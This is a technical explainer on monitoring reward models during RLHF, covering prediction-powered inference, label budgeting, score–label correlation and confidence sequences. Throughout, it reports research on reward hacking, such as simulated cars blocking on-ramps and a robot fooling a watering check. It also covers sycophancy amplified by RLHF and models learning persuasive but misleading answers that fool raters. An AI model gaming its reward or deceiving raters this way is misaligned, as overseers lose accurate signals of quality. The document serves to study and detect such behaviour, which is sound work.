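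*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), which considers applying a stand-in measure from one study to another, also notes that PPI needs at least some labels from the target population. In *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) write that existing versions of PPI have no general strategy for handling differences between the labeled and unlabeled data. They propose modified estimators for the case where the mix of inputs has changed.

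A standard correction for such a change is to weight each old output by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. This assumes that people would still rate the same output the same way. As the policies move apart, a few outputs receive most of the weight. By a common approximation, $n$ old labels are worth at most about $n\,e^{-D}$ new ones, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the current policy from the old one. At 0.1 nats, 200 old labels could be worth up to 181 new ones, but at 3.6 nats they are worth no more than about five.

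## Is a falling correlation itself a sign that true quality is diverging?

A falling correlation is not by itself a sign that true quality is diverging, because the correlation can fall steeply while quality keeps improving. Quality can also collapse while the correlation holds steady. A correlation that turns negative is a much stronger warning, because under the idealized reweighting described earlier, mean gold quality starts to fall exactly when the covariance between scores and labels among outputs to the same prompt drops below zero.

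### Where the correlation and the quality fell together

The best evidence for treating a falling correlation as a warning comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024). *Correlated Proxies* argues that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal across the behavior they have in mind. This reasoning underlies the paper's definition of reward hacking, given earlier, in which a policy optimized for a correlated proxy ends up with less true reward than the reference policy (the paper's "base policy").

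They tested the definition in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the policy controls a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is based on total commuting time. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but the trained cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic and left the cars on the ramps stuck. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In a diabetes simulator, it prioritizes the price of insulin over the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes appear watered. In the fifth environment, a language model is trained against a small reward model, and a larger one provides the true reward.

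In all five, proxy and true reward were correlated under the base policy. After training without any penalty for drift, the correlation broke down and true reward fell below the base policy's. The table gives median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Units differ between rows.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained without a penalty | Trained with the best chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
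| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column shows results with a penalty on chi-squared divergence, a different measure of drift. For the language model, the usual KL penalty did almost as well, at 16.81. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each penalty's strength using true reward, which a developer can't do during training.

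These results show that correlation and true quality can fall together, but not that a fall in correlation implies a fall in quality. The traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators came from an earlier study of reward hacking, so a fall in quality was to be expected. We can't tell from cases where hacking happened how often the correlation falls without a loss of quality. The definition of reward hacking doesn't answer this either, because it doesn't specify what happens to the correlation after optimization.

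### A guarantee that soon runs out

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a limit on how much quality can be lost. Let $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_g$ be the rises in mean score and mean gold label since the reference policy, each in standard deviations of the reference policy's outputs. Let $\rho_0$ be the starting correlation. For a language model that writes a single response,

$$\Delta_g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho_0}\left(\Delta_s-\sqrt{(1-\rho_0^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

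To compute the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, one divides each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, averages this ratio over the new policy's outputs, and subtracts 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly when the new policy starts to favor outputs that the reference policy rarely produces.

The proof uses the difference $s-\rho_0\,g$, which has variance $1-\rho_0^2$ under the reference policy when both quantities are standardized. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of this difference can move by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho_0^2)\,\chi^2}$. So if the mean score has risen a lot while $\chi^2$ is still small, the mean gold label must have risen too.

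In the normal example with a starting correlation of 0.6, the theorem soon stops ruling out a decline in mean gold quality. If exponential reweighting raises the mean score by $\Delta_s$ standard deviations, the chi-squared divergence is $e^{\Delta_s^2}-1$. A rise of one standard deviation gives $\chi^2=1.72$ and a lower bound of −0.08 on the change in mean gold quality, although the actual change is a rise of 0.6.

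*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* sharpens the bound by finding the worst case exactly. Among all true rewards with the given starting correlation, it looks for the one under which the new policy does worst. That reward is lowest for the outputs whose probability has grown most, beyond what their scores account for. The resulting bound is

$$\Delta_g \;\ge\; \rho_0\,\Delta_s-\sqrt{1-\rho_0^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_s^2}.$$

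| Rise in mean score | KL divergence (nats) | Actual rise in gold quality | Original bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.20 | −6.4 | −4.4 |

The sharper bound doesn't extend the range in which a team can be sure of an improvement. When the score has risen, both bounds are positive exactly when $\Delta_s^2$ exceeds $(1-\rho_0^2)\chi^2$. In the normal example, that condition fails once the mean score has risen by 0.91 standard deviations.

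Changing the minus sign in the sharper bound to a plus gives the best case. If the score rises by one standard deviation, mean gold quality could change by anything from −0.08 to 1.28. Only new labels can narrow this range. The *current* correlation appears in neither bound, so the bounds give no reason to treat a fall in it as evidence that gold quality has declined.

Policies trained on the sharper bound did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues under worst-case rewards, and about as well under the true ones. But the method needs a value for the starting correlation. The researchers tried several in each environment, settled on values from 0.3 to 0.9, and noted that there is no principled way to choose. Both bounds also require that the new policy do nothing the reference policy would never do, because the starting correlation gives no information about such behavior and its true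 reward could be arbitrarily low. Some policies trained with the original penalty still behaved in ways the reference policy never would, apparently because the network that estimates the probability ratios was undertrained.

### Why the correlation alone can mislead

In both the normal model of best-of-n and OpenAI's summarization experiments with human judges, the reward model's scores correlated less with the gold labels after optimization, even though the outputs had improved.

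True quality can also diverge from the reward model's score without any fall in correlation. Suppose that training teaches a policy to end every answer with the same paragraph of boilerplate, for which the reward model adds one point and people take off half a point. Because these shifts are the same for every answer, the correlation, the slope, the residual variance and the label saving don't change. The divergence appears only in the means, where the gap between score and rating has widened by 1.5 points.

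### What the covariance reveals

For a single prompt, let $t=1/\beta$ be the strength of optimization, so that the policy gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,s(y)}$. Its mean gold label is

$$\mathbb{E}_t[g]=\frac{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,s(y)}\,g(y)}{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,s(y)}}.$$

Differentiating an exponential with respect to $t$ multiplies it by $s(y)$. The quotient rule then gives

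$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[g]=\mathbb{E}_t[g\,s]-\mathbb{E}_t[g]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s]=\mathrm{Cov}_t(g,s).$$

A little more optimization therefore raises mean gold quality if better outputs to this prompt currently tend to score higher, and lowers it if they tend to score lower. With many prompts, the rate of change is the average within-prompt covariance. The mean score, as noted earlier, rises at a rate equal to its own variance. Dividing one rate by the other gives

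$$\frac{\text{gold gained}}{\text{proxy gained}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(g,s)}{\mathrm{Var}_t(s)},$$

which is the regression slope.

The correlation has the same sign as the slope, but its size also depends on how widely the scores and labels vary. In the training run with three checkpoints, the correlation fell early on only because the scores bunched together. If that run had followed the idealized path, a one-point rise in mean score would have raised quality as much at the midpoint as at the start, and half as much at the end. Returns are diminishing when the slope falls towards zero, and quality peaks when the slope turns from positive to negative.

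A team that tunes PPI already estimates a slope, but that slope is pooled across prompts and can stay well above zero after the within-prompt slope has turned negative.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a version that covers the whole path at once. The total change in mean gold since the reference policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_t[g]-\mathbb{E}_0[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\!\left(g,\,e^{t\,s}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{t\,s}\right]},$$

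where the subscript 0 refers to the reference policy's outputs. Any property of an output can take the place of $g$. They used agreement with a user's false belief, a form of *sycophancy*. Under weak optimization, sycophancy grows if the answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the result, because the exponential gives them so much weight. In their experiments, the reward gap predicted whether the behavior would become more or less common.

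### An example with three outputs

Suppose the policy can give only three answers to a prompt, one dull, one good and one bad. Their probabilities under the reference policy are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 3, and their gold labels are 0, 1 and −2, so the reward model badly overrates the bad answer.

| Strength $t$ | Share of bad answer | Mean score | Mean gold | Slope | Correlation | Label saving |
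|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.82 | 0.23 | −0.51 | −0.50 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 1.38 | −0.17 | −0.88 | −0.79 | 62% |

Between $t=0$ and $t=0.5$, the label saving vanishes while the policy improves. Mean gold peaks at $t\approx0.52$, where the covariance is zero and the scores save no labels. Further optimization makes the scores informative again, because a high score now usually means a bad answer. By $t=1.5$ the saving is more than twice its starting value, so a team that plotted only the saving would see a dip and a strong recovery, even though the policy is now much worse than the reference policy.

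The policy first becomes worse than the reference policy at $t\approx0.89$, where reward hacking begins under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. By then the correlation is about −0.4. It turns negative earlier, when stopping would still keep nearly all of the improvement.

Shapira and colleagues' formula could in principle predict this whole course from labels on the reference policy's outputs. But a random sample of 200 such outputs would contain the bad answer twice on average, and 13% of samples would not contain it, so the scores in those samples would match the labels perfectly.

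### Direction and distance

The covariance describes the next small step of optimization and doesn't measure how much quality has already been lost. Suppose the flattering phrase from the earlier example, which appears in 1% of outputs and adds three points to the score, also lowers the gold label by three points. The correlation starts at 0.47. Mean gold rises at first, peaks at $t\approx0.7$ and then falls as the phrase spreads. At $t=1.5$, when the phrase appears in about half of outputs, the correlation is −0.51. At $t\approx3.1$ the phrase appears in 99% of outputs and the correlation is back at 0.47, but mean gold is 1.1 points below where it started.

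This is consistent with the identity. Once almost every output contains the phrase, further optimization again favors answers that are better in other ways, so mean gold is rising again, but from a much lower level. A team that labeled only the first and last checkpoints would find the same correlation at both, but also the drop in mean gold.

The example also shows that mean gold can change direction more than once. Khalaf and colleagues state that under best-of-n and exponential reweighting, true reward changes direction at most once, so it can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. Their theorem is worded for any bounded true reward, but it also needs the expected gold label to change direction at most once as the score increases. In the phrase example, the expected label rises with the score among ordinary outputs, drops where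 outputs with the phrase predominate, and then rises again. Capping extreme labels to bound them would not remove this pattern.

### How real optimization departs from the path

Under best-of-n, mean gold can peak after the covariance turns negative. With the same three answers, the correlation among the winners turns negative at four candidates, when mean gold is 0.64, but mean gold keeps rising until seven candidates, where it reaches 0.71. It keeps rising because extra candidates are still replacing dull answers with good ones, and the size of the bad answer's lead in score doesn't matter, since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

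For continuous scores, the corresponding identity uses the logarithm of a score's percentile among the reference policy's outputs. If $U$ is that percentile as a fraction between 0 and 1, the winner's density relative to the reference policy is $n\,U^{n-1}$, and treating $n$ as continuous gives

$$\frac{d}{dn}\,\mathbb{E}_n[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_n(g,\log U).$$

Shapira and colleagues give the matching formula for the total change, which is $n$ times the covariance between $g$ and $U^{n-1}$ under the reference policy.

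Reinforcement learning departs from the path in other ways. In a simple case that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyze, every output has its own adjustable parameter and training follows the gradient of the mean score. Leaving out the KL penalty, mean gold then changes at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(g(y)-\bar g\big)\big(s(y)-\bar s\big),$$

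where the bars denote means under the current policy. The covariance weights each output by its probability, but this sum uses the probability squared, so rare outputs count for much less. At the point where exponential reweighting reaches its peak in the three-answer example, the bad answer has a probability of only 4%. A gradient step from there would still raise mean gold.

A language model's outputs share parameters, so an update that makes one answer more probable also changes the answers to other prompts. This can spread a pattern such as the boilerplate paragraph to every output at once. Comparing the outputs of a single checkpoint can't reveal harm that they all share.

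Mean gold reward can also level off because training has slowed. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for any fixed gain, in proxy or gold reward, grows at least as fast as $1/\sqrt[3]{v}$, where $v$ is the average within-prompt variance of the scores under the initial policy. This holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly, because the gradient almost vanishes if the scores are nearly equal. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that training on a proxy with more widely spread scores could lead to better results than training on the true reward. A flat gold curve is therefore weak evidence that the proxy has started to favor worse outputs.

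### The shape of measured curves

Detailed curves of gold quality under optimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose 2022 experiments used a model as the judge. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that mean gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\gamma d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\gamma\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ (written $\beta$ in their paper) differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. They chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

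In the normal example of exponential reweighting, mean gold is $0.85\,d$, so $\gamma$ is zero and there is no peak. A larger $\gamma$ means that returns shrink faster. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute part of the shortfall in gold reward to noise in the scores, which lowers $\alpha$. They think $\gamma$ mostly reflects the reward model's failures on outputs unlike its training data. Larger reward models had a smaller $\gamma$.

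For best-of-n, each unit of $d$ adds $\alpha-2\gamma d$ to the mean gold score, so returns fall linearly and reach zero at $d=\alpha/(2\gamma)$. The policy has made three-quarters of its total gain at a quarter of the KL divergence where quality peaks, so diminishing returns set in long before quality declines. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, returns drop faster early and more slowly later, but the formula gives infinite returns at $d=0$, and the researchers say it probably doesn't hold near the start of training.

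Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards and peaked at a higher gold reward. This is a reason to track gold reward gained per unit of proxy reward gained. But the curves plot averages over each policy's outputs, so they don't show whether the covariance within each checkpoint changed sign at the peak.

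### When the human labels are wrong

So far the gold label has stood for true quality, but people can misjudge an answer too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that labelers sometimes choose outputs that only appear to do what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their own experiments can't capture this problem, because the gold judge is correct by definition. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar problem with their gold judge. Enough optimization could exploit it too, so they decided against training a language model directly on its scores.

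Suppose the bad answer in the three-answer example is wrong but persuasive, and raters who don't have time to check it rate it 3 instead of −2. The human labels then equal the proxy scores of 0, 1 and 3, so the correlation is 1 at every strength of optimization, and the reward model appears to make almost all human labels unnecessary. But as $t$ increases from 0 to 1.5, the mean rating rises from 0.32 to 1.38 while true quality falls from 0.27 to −0.17. PPI would estimate the mean rating very precisely, and the covariance would stay positive throughout.

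There is evidence that language models can learn to produce such answers. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) discusses a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback shifted from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones that exploited raters' biases. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry. Xu argues that such shifts can be sudden because, when two kinds of answer earn almost the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can move the optimal policy from one to the other.

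Shapira and colleagues traced the same problem from the raters to the policy. If raters tend to prefer answers that confirm the user's beliefs, a reward model trained on their comparisons learns to reward agreeing with the user, and optimization then makes the policy do so more often. New labels from the same raters would share the bias, so the reward model would seem accurate when tested on them.

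Better labels can make a reward model look worse. If the team in the three-answer example replaced its hurried raters with people who checked each answer, the measured correlation at $t=0.5$ would drop from 1 to 0.03 without any change in the policy.

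## How can the fall be monitored with few human labels?

With a few hundred human labels per checkpoint, a team can tell whether average quality is still rising and whether the reward model's scores have diverged from human ratings, but it can estimate the correlation only roughly. The team learns more by separately tracking the quantities that determine the correlation, because they point to different causes of the fall. One of them, the spread of the scores, can be measured without labels.

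### A routine for each checkpoint

If the team rescaled its scores before training with a regression of ratings on scores, the slope starts at 1 and the mean gap at zero. The conversion then has to stay fixed, because refitting it at each checkpoint would reset both numbers and erase the changes that the team wants to see. At every checkpoint, the team should:

1. Draw one new output from the current policy for each of 10,000 random prompts, always at the same sampling temperature.
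2. Score every output with the reward model.
3. Choose a random sample for people to rate, without showing them the scores or the checkpoint number.
4. Estimate the best PPI weight afresh, since an outdated one can waste labels, and compute the mean rating with its confidence interval.
5. Record the mean gap, the slope, the residual variance, the variance of the proxy scores and the within-prompt covariance.

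| What changes | What happens to the correlation | Likely cause | Is quality falling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the spread of scores shrinks | Falls | Optimization has narrowed the range of scores | Probably not, since a point of score is worth as much as before |
| The slope flattens | Falls | Returns are diminishing, or a flaw in the proxy affects some outputs | Not yet, if the within-prompt covariance is still positive |
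| The residual variance grows | Falls | Outputs differ in ways the score misses, or raters disagree more | Unclear until some outputs get a second rating |
| Only the mean gap widens | Holds steady | Nearly all outputs share a feature that the reward model overrates | Possible, and the mean rating will show it |
| The within-prompt covariance turns negative | May hold steady if prompts differ a lot | The reward model prefers the worse of two answers | Likely to fall with more optimization |

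Several of these changes can occur together. The flattering phrase in the earlier example reduced the slope, raised the residual variance, widened the gap and spread the scores out. The gap can also widen while quality improves. In the running case, if the reference policy's mean rating was 4.5, quality has risen by 0.7 points, even though the score overstates the gain.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar routine in a commercial system, where a language-model judge screens explanations of recommendations. Each week human raters label about 300 explanations, spread across the judge's possible decisions and weighted towards newer catalog items. The acceptable range for the judge's performance widens when the raters disagree more with each other, so a week of hard cases isn't mistaken for a failing judge. The judge stayed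 within that range throughout a large online test, but the weekly review repeatedly found kinds of failure that the agreement scores didn't reflect. That is a good reason for the team to read the rated outputs as well as track the scores.

### Rating two answers to the same prompt

The within-prompt covariance shows whether a little more optimization would help or hurt, but the team can't estimate it from one answer per prompt. It needs a second, independently drawn answer to some of them. For $m$ such prompts, with ratings $g_{i1}, g_{i2}$ and scores $s_{i1}, s_{i2}$, the estimate is half the average product of the two differences:

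$$\widehat{C}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(g_{i1}-g_{i2})(s_{i1}-s_{i2})}{2}.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives two products that pair a rating with the same answer's score, minus two that pair it with the other answer's score. The first two each average $\mathbb{E}[gs]$, and the other two each average $\mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$ because the answers are independent draws. The total averages twice the covariance, so we divide by two. If an easy prompt raises both ratings by the same amount, the increase cancels in the difference. A rater's leniency also cancels if the same person rates both answers.

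In the earlier table of easy, medium and hard prompts, the answer to each prompt that scored one point higher was rated one point lower. If the two answers to each prompt were random draws from a policy, the estimate would be −0.5, even though the pooled correlation was 0.83. Dividing the estimate by half the average squared score difference gives the within-prompt slope.

Pairs make the mean rating somewhat less precise, because a second answer to the same prompt adds less information than an answer to a new prompt. If half of the residual variance comes from differences between prompts, 200 labels on 100 prompts give about the same precision as 133 labels on separate prompts. Splitting the 200 labels into 50 pairs and 100 single answers raises that number to about 160. If the sample includes any pairs, the team has to compute standard errors with the prompt as the unit, because the two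 ratings in a pair aren't independent.

With 100 pairs and normally distributed data, a measured within-prompt correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.50, so the team can be fairly confident that the correlation is positive. If the true correlation were 0.1, the team would need nearly 800 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that it isn't zero. A small number of labels can therefore establish that the policy is well short of the quality peak, or well past it, but can't locate the peak.

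### What a few hundred labels can detect

Confidence intervals for a correlation usually rely on Fisher's transformation, $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ whatever the true correlation. With 100 labels, an estimated correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.63, so the label saving could be anywhere from 11% to 40%.

Changes in the correlation are even harder to detect, because the estimates at both checkpoints are noisy. Detecting a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 with 80% probability takes about 220 labels at each checkpoint, and detecting a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 takes about 760. The team's 200 labels give it a 76% chance of detecting the larger fall. If the decline is steady and the team fits a trend through five checkpoints instead of comparing the first with the last, the chance rises to about 85%.

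The same labels are more useful for measuring the mean gap between rating and score. With a starting correlation of 0.6, this gap has a standard deviation of 1.2 points across outputs, so 200 labels give its mean to within 0.17 points. The team can detect the 0.4-point gap of the running example with an 80% chance from about 140 labels at each checkpoint. If it rates 1,000 of the reference policy's outputs once and reuses those ratings in every comparison, later checkpoints need only about 75 labels to detect the same gap, and about 125 to detect the fall in correlation from 0.6 to 0.4.

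The slope gets harder to measure as the scores vary less. At the start of the earlier three-checkpoint run, 200 labels would give the rescaled slope to within about 0.18. At the midpoint, where the slope is the same but the scores are less spread out, the margin is 0.32. The same number of labels would give the residual variance to within about 20% if the residuals are roughly normal. The team would have only about an even chance of detecting the one-third increase that the flattering phrase caused.

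### Spending labels where the errors are

A random sample contains mostly typical outputs, but the errors that optimization exploits may be concentrated among the highest scores. If the team labels 200 random outputs, about ten will fall in the top 5% of scores, which gives a margin of error of 0.74 points on that group's mean gap. Labeling 50 outputs from that group instead reduces the margin to 0.33.

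The team can do this without biasing the overall mean by dividing the outputs into *strata*, or bands of score, making a separate PPI estimate in each, and weighting the estimates by the bands' shares of all outputs. Under Neyman's rule from survey sampling, the best number of labels for a band is proportional to its share times the standard deviation of its residuals.

Oversampling the top 5% can also make the estimate of the overall mean more precise, but only if the residuals vary sufficiently more in that group than in the rest. Suppose 50 of 200 labels go to the top 5%. If the residuals vary equally in both groups, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 165 proportionally allocated labels. If their standard deviation is three times as large in the top group, the estimate is as precise as one from about 216. The best allocation in that case gives the top group 27 labels and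 matches the precision of about 231 proportionally allocated labels.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combined these ideas in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They split outputs into ten equal bands by score and tuned $\lambda$ separately in each. They proved that, for large samples, stratifying with proportional allocation is never less precise than ordinary PPI with the same weight. In simulations where the scorer's bias differed between two groups, ordinary PPI barely improved on human labels alone, while stratified PPI improved on them considerably.

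On Seahorse, a dataset of rated summaries, stratification narrowed the intervals by as much as 20% relative to human labels alone, compared with 10% for ordinary PPI. Fisch and colleagues also report that 300 ratings with the scorer were about as informative as 600 without it. That looks overstated, since doubling the sample narrows an interval by 29%, more than the 20% stratification achieved.

With ten bands, the team would have 20 labels in each, too few to tune a weight unless the correlation within the band exceeds about 0.24. Three or four bands, or one weight shared by all bands, would be safer. Fisch and colleagues estimated the residual spread from the scorer's confidence. An ordinary reward model doesn't output its confidence, but the team could estimate the spread from the previous checkpoint's labels instead. A poor estimate of the spread would make the result less precise but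 wouldn't bias it.

Stratifying also helps find local problems. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a drop in quality that was confined to one topic and that the cheap scorer couldn't detect. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected a mild drop, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when a stronger judge labeled 30% of the items. The stronger judge was a language model, so the result shows that separate tests help, but not how many human labels they need.

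Instead of using bands, the team can give each output its own probability $\pi_i$ of receiving a label. With $M$ scored outputs, and $\xi_i$ equal to 1 if output $i$ gets a label and 0 otherwise, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\lambda s_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(g_i-\lambda s_i)\right].$$

A labeled output that had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen for labeling counts ten times in the correction, which makes up for the nine similar outputs that weren't chosen. The estimate stays unbiased if every probability is known and above zero. The slope, the residual variance and the correlation need the same weights, because an unweighted sample with many extreme scores would have a different correlation from the policy's outputs as a whole.

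Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, set the probability of collecting a human label for each item in proportion to the square root of the expected squared error of the language model's annotation. They asked the language model how confident it was in each annotation and trained a second model to predict the first one's errors from its answers, updating the second model as human labels came in. This reduced the human annotations needed by more than 25% in studies of politeness, stance and political bias. The saving comes partly from using the language model's annotations and partly from choosing which items people label.

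*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that estimates each task's best weight and residual variance as it collects labels. Compared with an equal split that also used PPI, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels in synthetic tests but only up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey of 68 questions. The residual variance differed tenfold between the easiest and hardest survey questions, but Neyman's rule uses standard deviations, which differed only about threefold, and most questions were closer together than that.

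At the other extreme, Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, reached an effective sample size nearly three times the number of labels on chest X-rays. They were comparing how common an enlarged heart was in two age groups, one much smaller than the other, so careful allocation could help more than it would for a single average. Li also cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, for PPI estimates of a mean, adaptive sampling driven by uncertainty is asymptotically no better than a fixed labeling rate. A team that only wants each checkpoint's mean rating should expect a modest gain, and the stronger reason to oversample high scores is to inspect the responses that receive them.

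### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose a team collects new labels at each of 20 checkpoints and stops to investigate as soon as a 95% interval for the change in the mean gap excludes zero. Even if the gap never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

Li measured false alarms on fixed sets of human-labeled items that a judge scored repeatedly. A standard test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A method built for continuous monitoring did so in 3%. Testing on fixed items can detect changes in the judge but not drift in the policy. A frozen reward model would always pass such a test, even if its scores had become useless for the current policy's outputs.

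The team can check the results after every label and stop at any time if it uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary confidence interval, whose guarantee holds only at one sample size chosen in advance.

This freedom requires more labels. For normal data with known variance, a standard confidence sequence is at best about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary interval, so it needs about 2.4 times as many labels for the same margin. If the team knows it will check exactly 20 times, it can divide the 5% error rate by 20 and use ordinary intervals at the 99.75% level. This takes about as many labels as a confidence sequence for the same margin. With the number of labels unchanged, it widens the 0.17-point margin on the mean gap to 0.26.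 Confidence sequences are more useful when the number of checks isn't fixed in advance, or when the team wants to check results while still collecting labels.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined PPI with a confidence sequence. Their method needs a loss between 0 and 1, so the team would convert a rating $g$ to $(7-g)/6$. From the reference policy's outputs it computes an upper bound $U_0$ on the mean loss. At each checkpoint it makes a PPI estimate of the current loss, averages the estimates of all checkpoints so far, and subtracts the margin of a confidence sequence to get a lower bound $L_t$. It raises an alarm if

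$$L_t>U_0+\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the increase it is willing to tolerate. A tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to 0.3 rating points. If the true average never exceeds the baseline by more than $\epsilon$, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates, however the outputs change. For the estimates to stay unbiased, the weight on the proxy at each checkpoint must come from earlier checkpoints only. After a sudden change the weight will be out of date for one round, which costs precision but not validity.

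The running average makes this method slow to detect a late decline. Suppose ten checkpoints match the reference policy, and quality then drops by 0.6 points and stays there. After ten bad checkpoints the average drop is exactly 0.3, which only equals the alarm threshold, so even with perfect data the alarm could not trigger until the eleventh. Optimized policies often improve before they decline, which delays the alarm further. The team would do better to restart the comparison from its best checkpoint and divide the permitted error rate among the restarts.

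A monitor could also track the mean gap (gold label minus proxy score) separately. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds one confidence sequence for the mean proxy score and another for the mean gap, then adds them. Both parts remain visible, so a widening gap can be seen even when the proxy score is rising.

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) obtains similar guarantees from a betting scheme. A gambler starts with one unit and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if it were true. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 is good evidence of a change. In the paper's version, the gambler bets on the proxy's prediction for every output and corrects the bet whenever a human label arrives. The predictor and the labeling rule may change along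 the way, as long as they depend only on past data. However, the bets must be small if labels are rare. With labels for 2% of outputs and a hypothesized mean in the middle of the scale, each bet can risk only about 1% of the gambler's money.

### Warnings that need no labels

The team can measure the spread of scores almost exactly from 10,000 outputs, use it to forecast the label saving, and test that forecast on the labeled outputs. At the midpoint of the earlier three-checkpoint run, for example, the narrower spread alone implies a saving of about 16%. A much lower saving among the labeled outputs would suggest that the slope has flattened or the residuals have grown.

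Tracking KL divergence from the reference policy and disagreement between reward models also requires no new human labels. But policies with equal KL divergence can have very different correlations, and reward models can share mistakes.

These measurements depend only on outputs, probabilities and scores, so they would be the same whether people liked or disliked the boilerplate paragraph from the earlier example, and only human ratings would show the difference.

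Reading the outputs can reveal more than these summary numbers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a judge that gave a bonus for a planted feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They dated the start of hacking to the step when the gap between biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature had both passed set thresholds. An automated detector compared early outputs with late ones, using only the prompts, grading criteria, outputs and biased scores. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the start was off by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six.

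The result is encouraging for simple shortcuts, but each run had only one planted bias, and the clean scores came from a language model instead of people. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Detecting an increase in self-praise also doesn't show how much people mind it.

Such warnings can still help the team decide when to collect labels. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in these runs, and in five of the six, the planted feature became at least 40% more common within the next 100 steps. A team that collected labels only every 200 steps could miss the start of this change, but if it also checked the logs every ten steps, it could see a warning and label the next checkpoint early.

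## What can be done once the savings are gone?

When a reward model no longer saves human labels, the team can use human labels alone and work out in advance how many it will need. It can also try to make the model's scores informative again, or change the reward that the policy trains on. Some remedies improve only the measurement, without changing that reward.

### The price of human labels alone

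Suppose the ratings have a variance of 1 and the team wants a standard error of 0.05. With abundant scores and the best weight, it needs

$$n=\frac{1-\rho^2}{0.05^2}=400\,(1-\rho^2)$$

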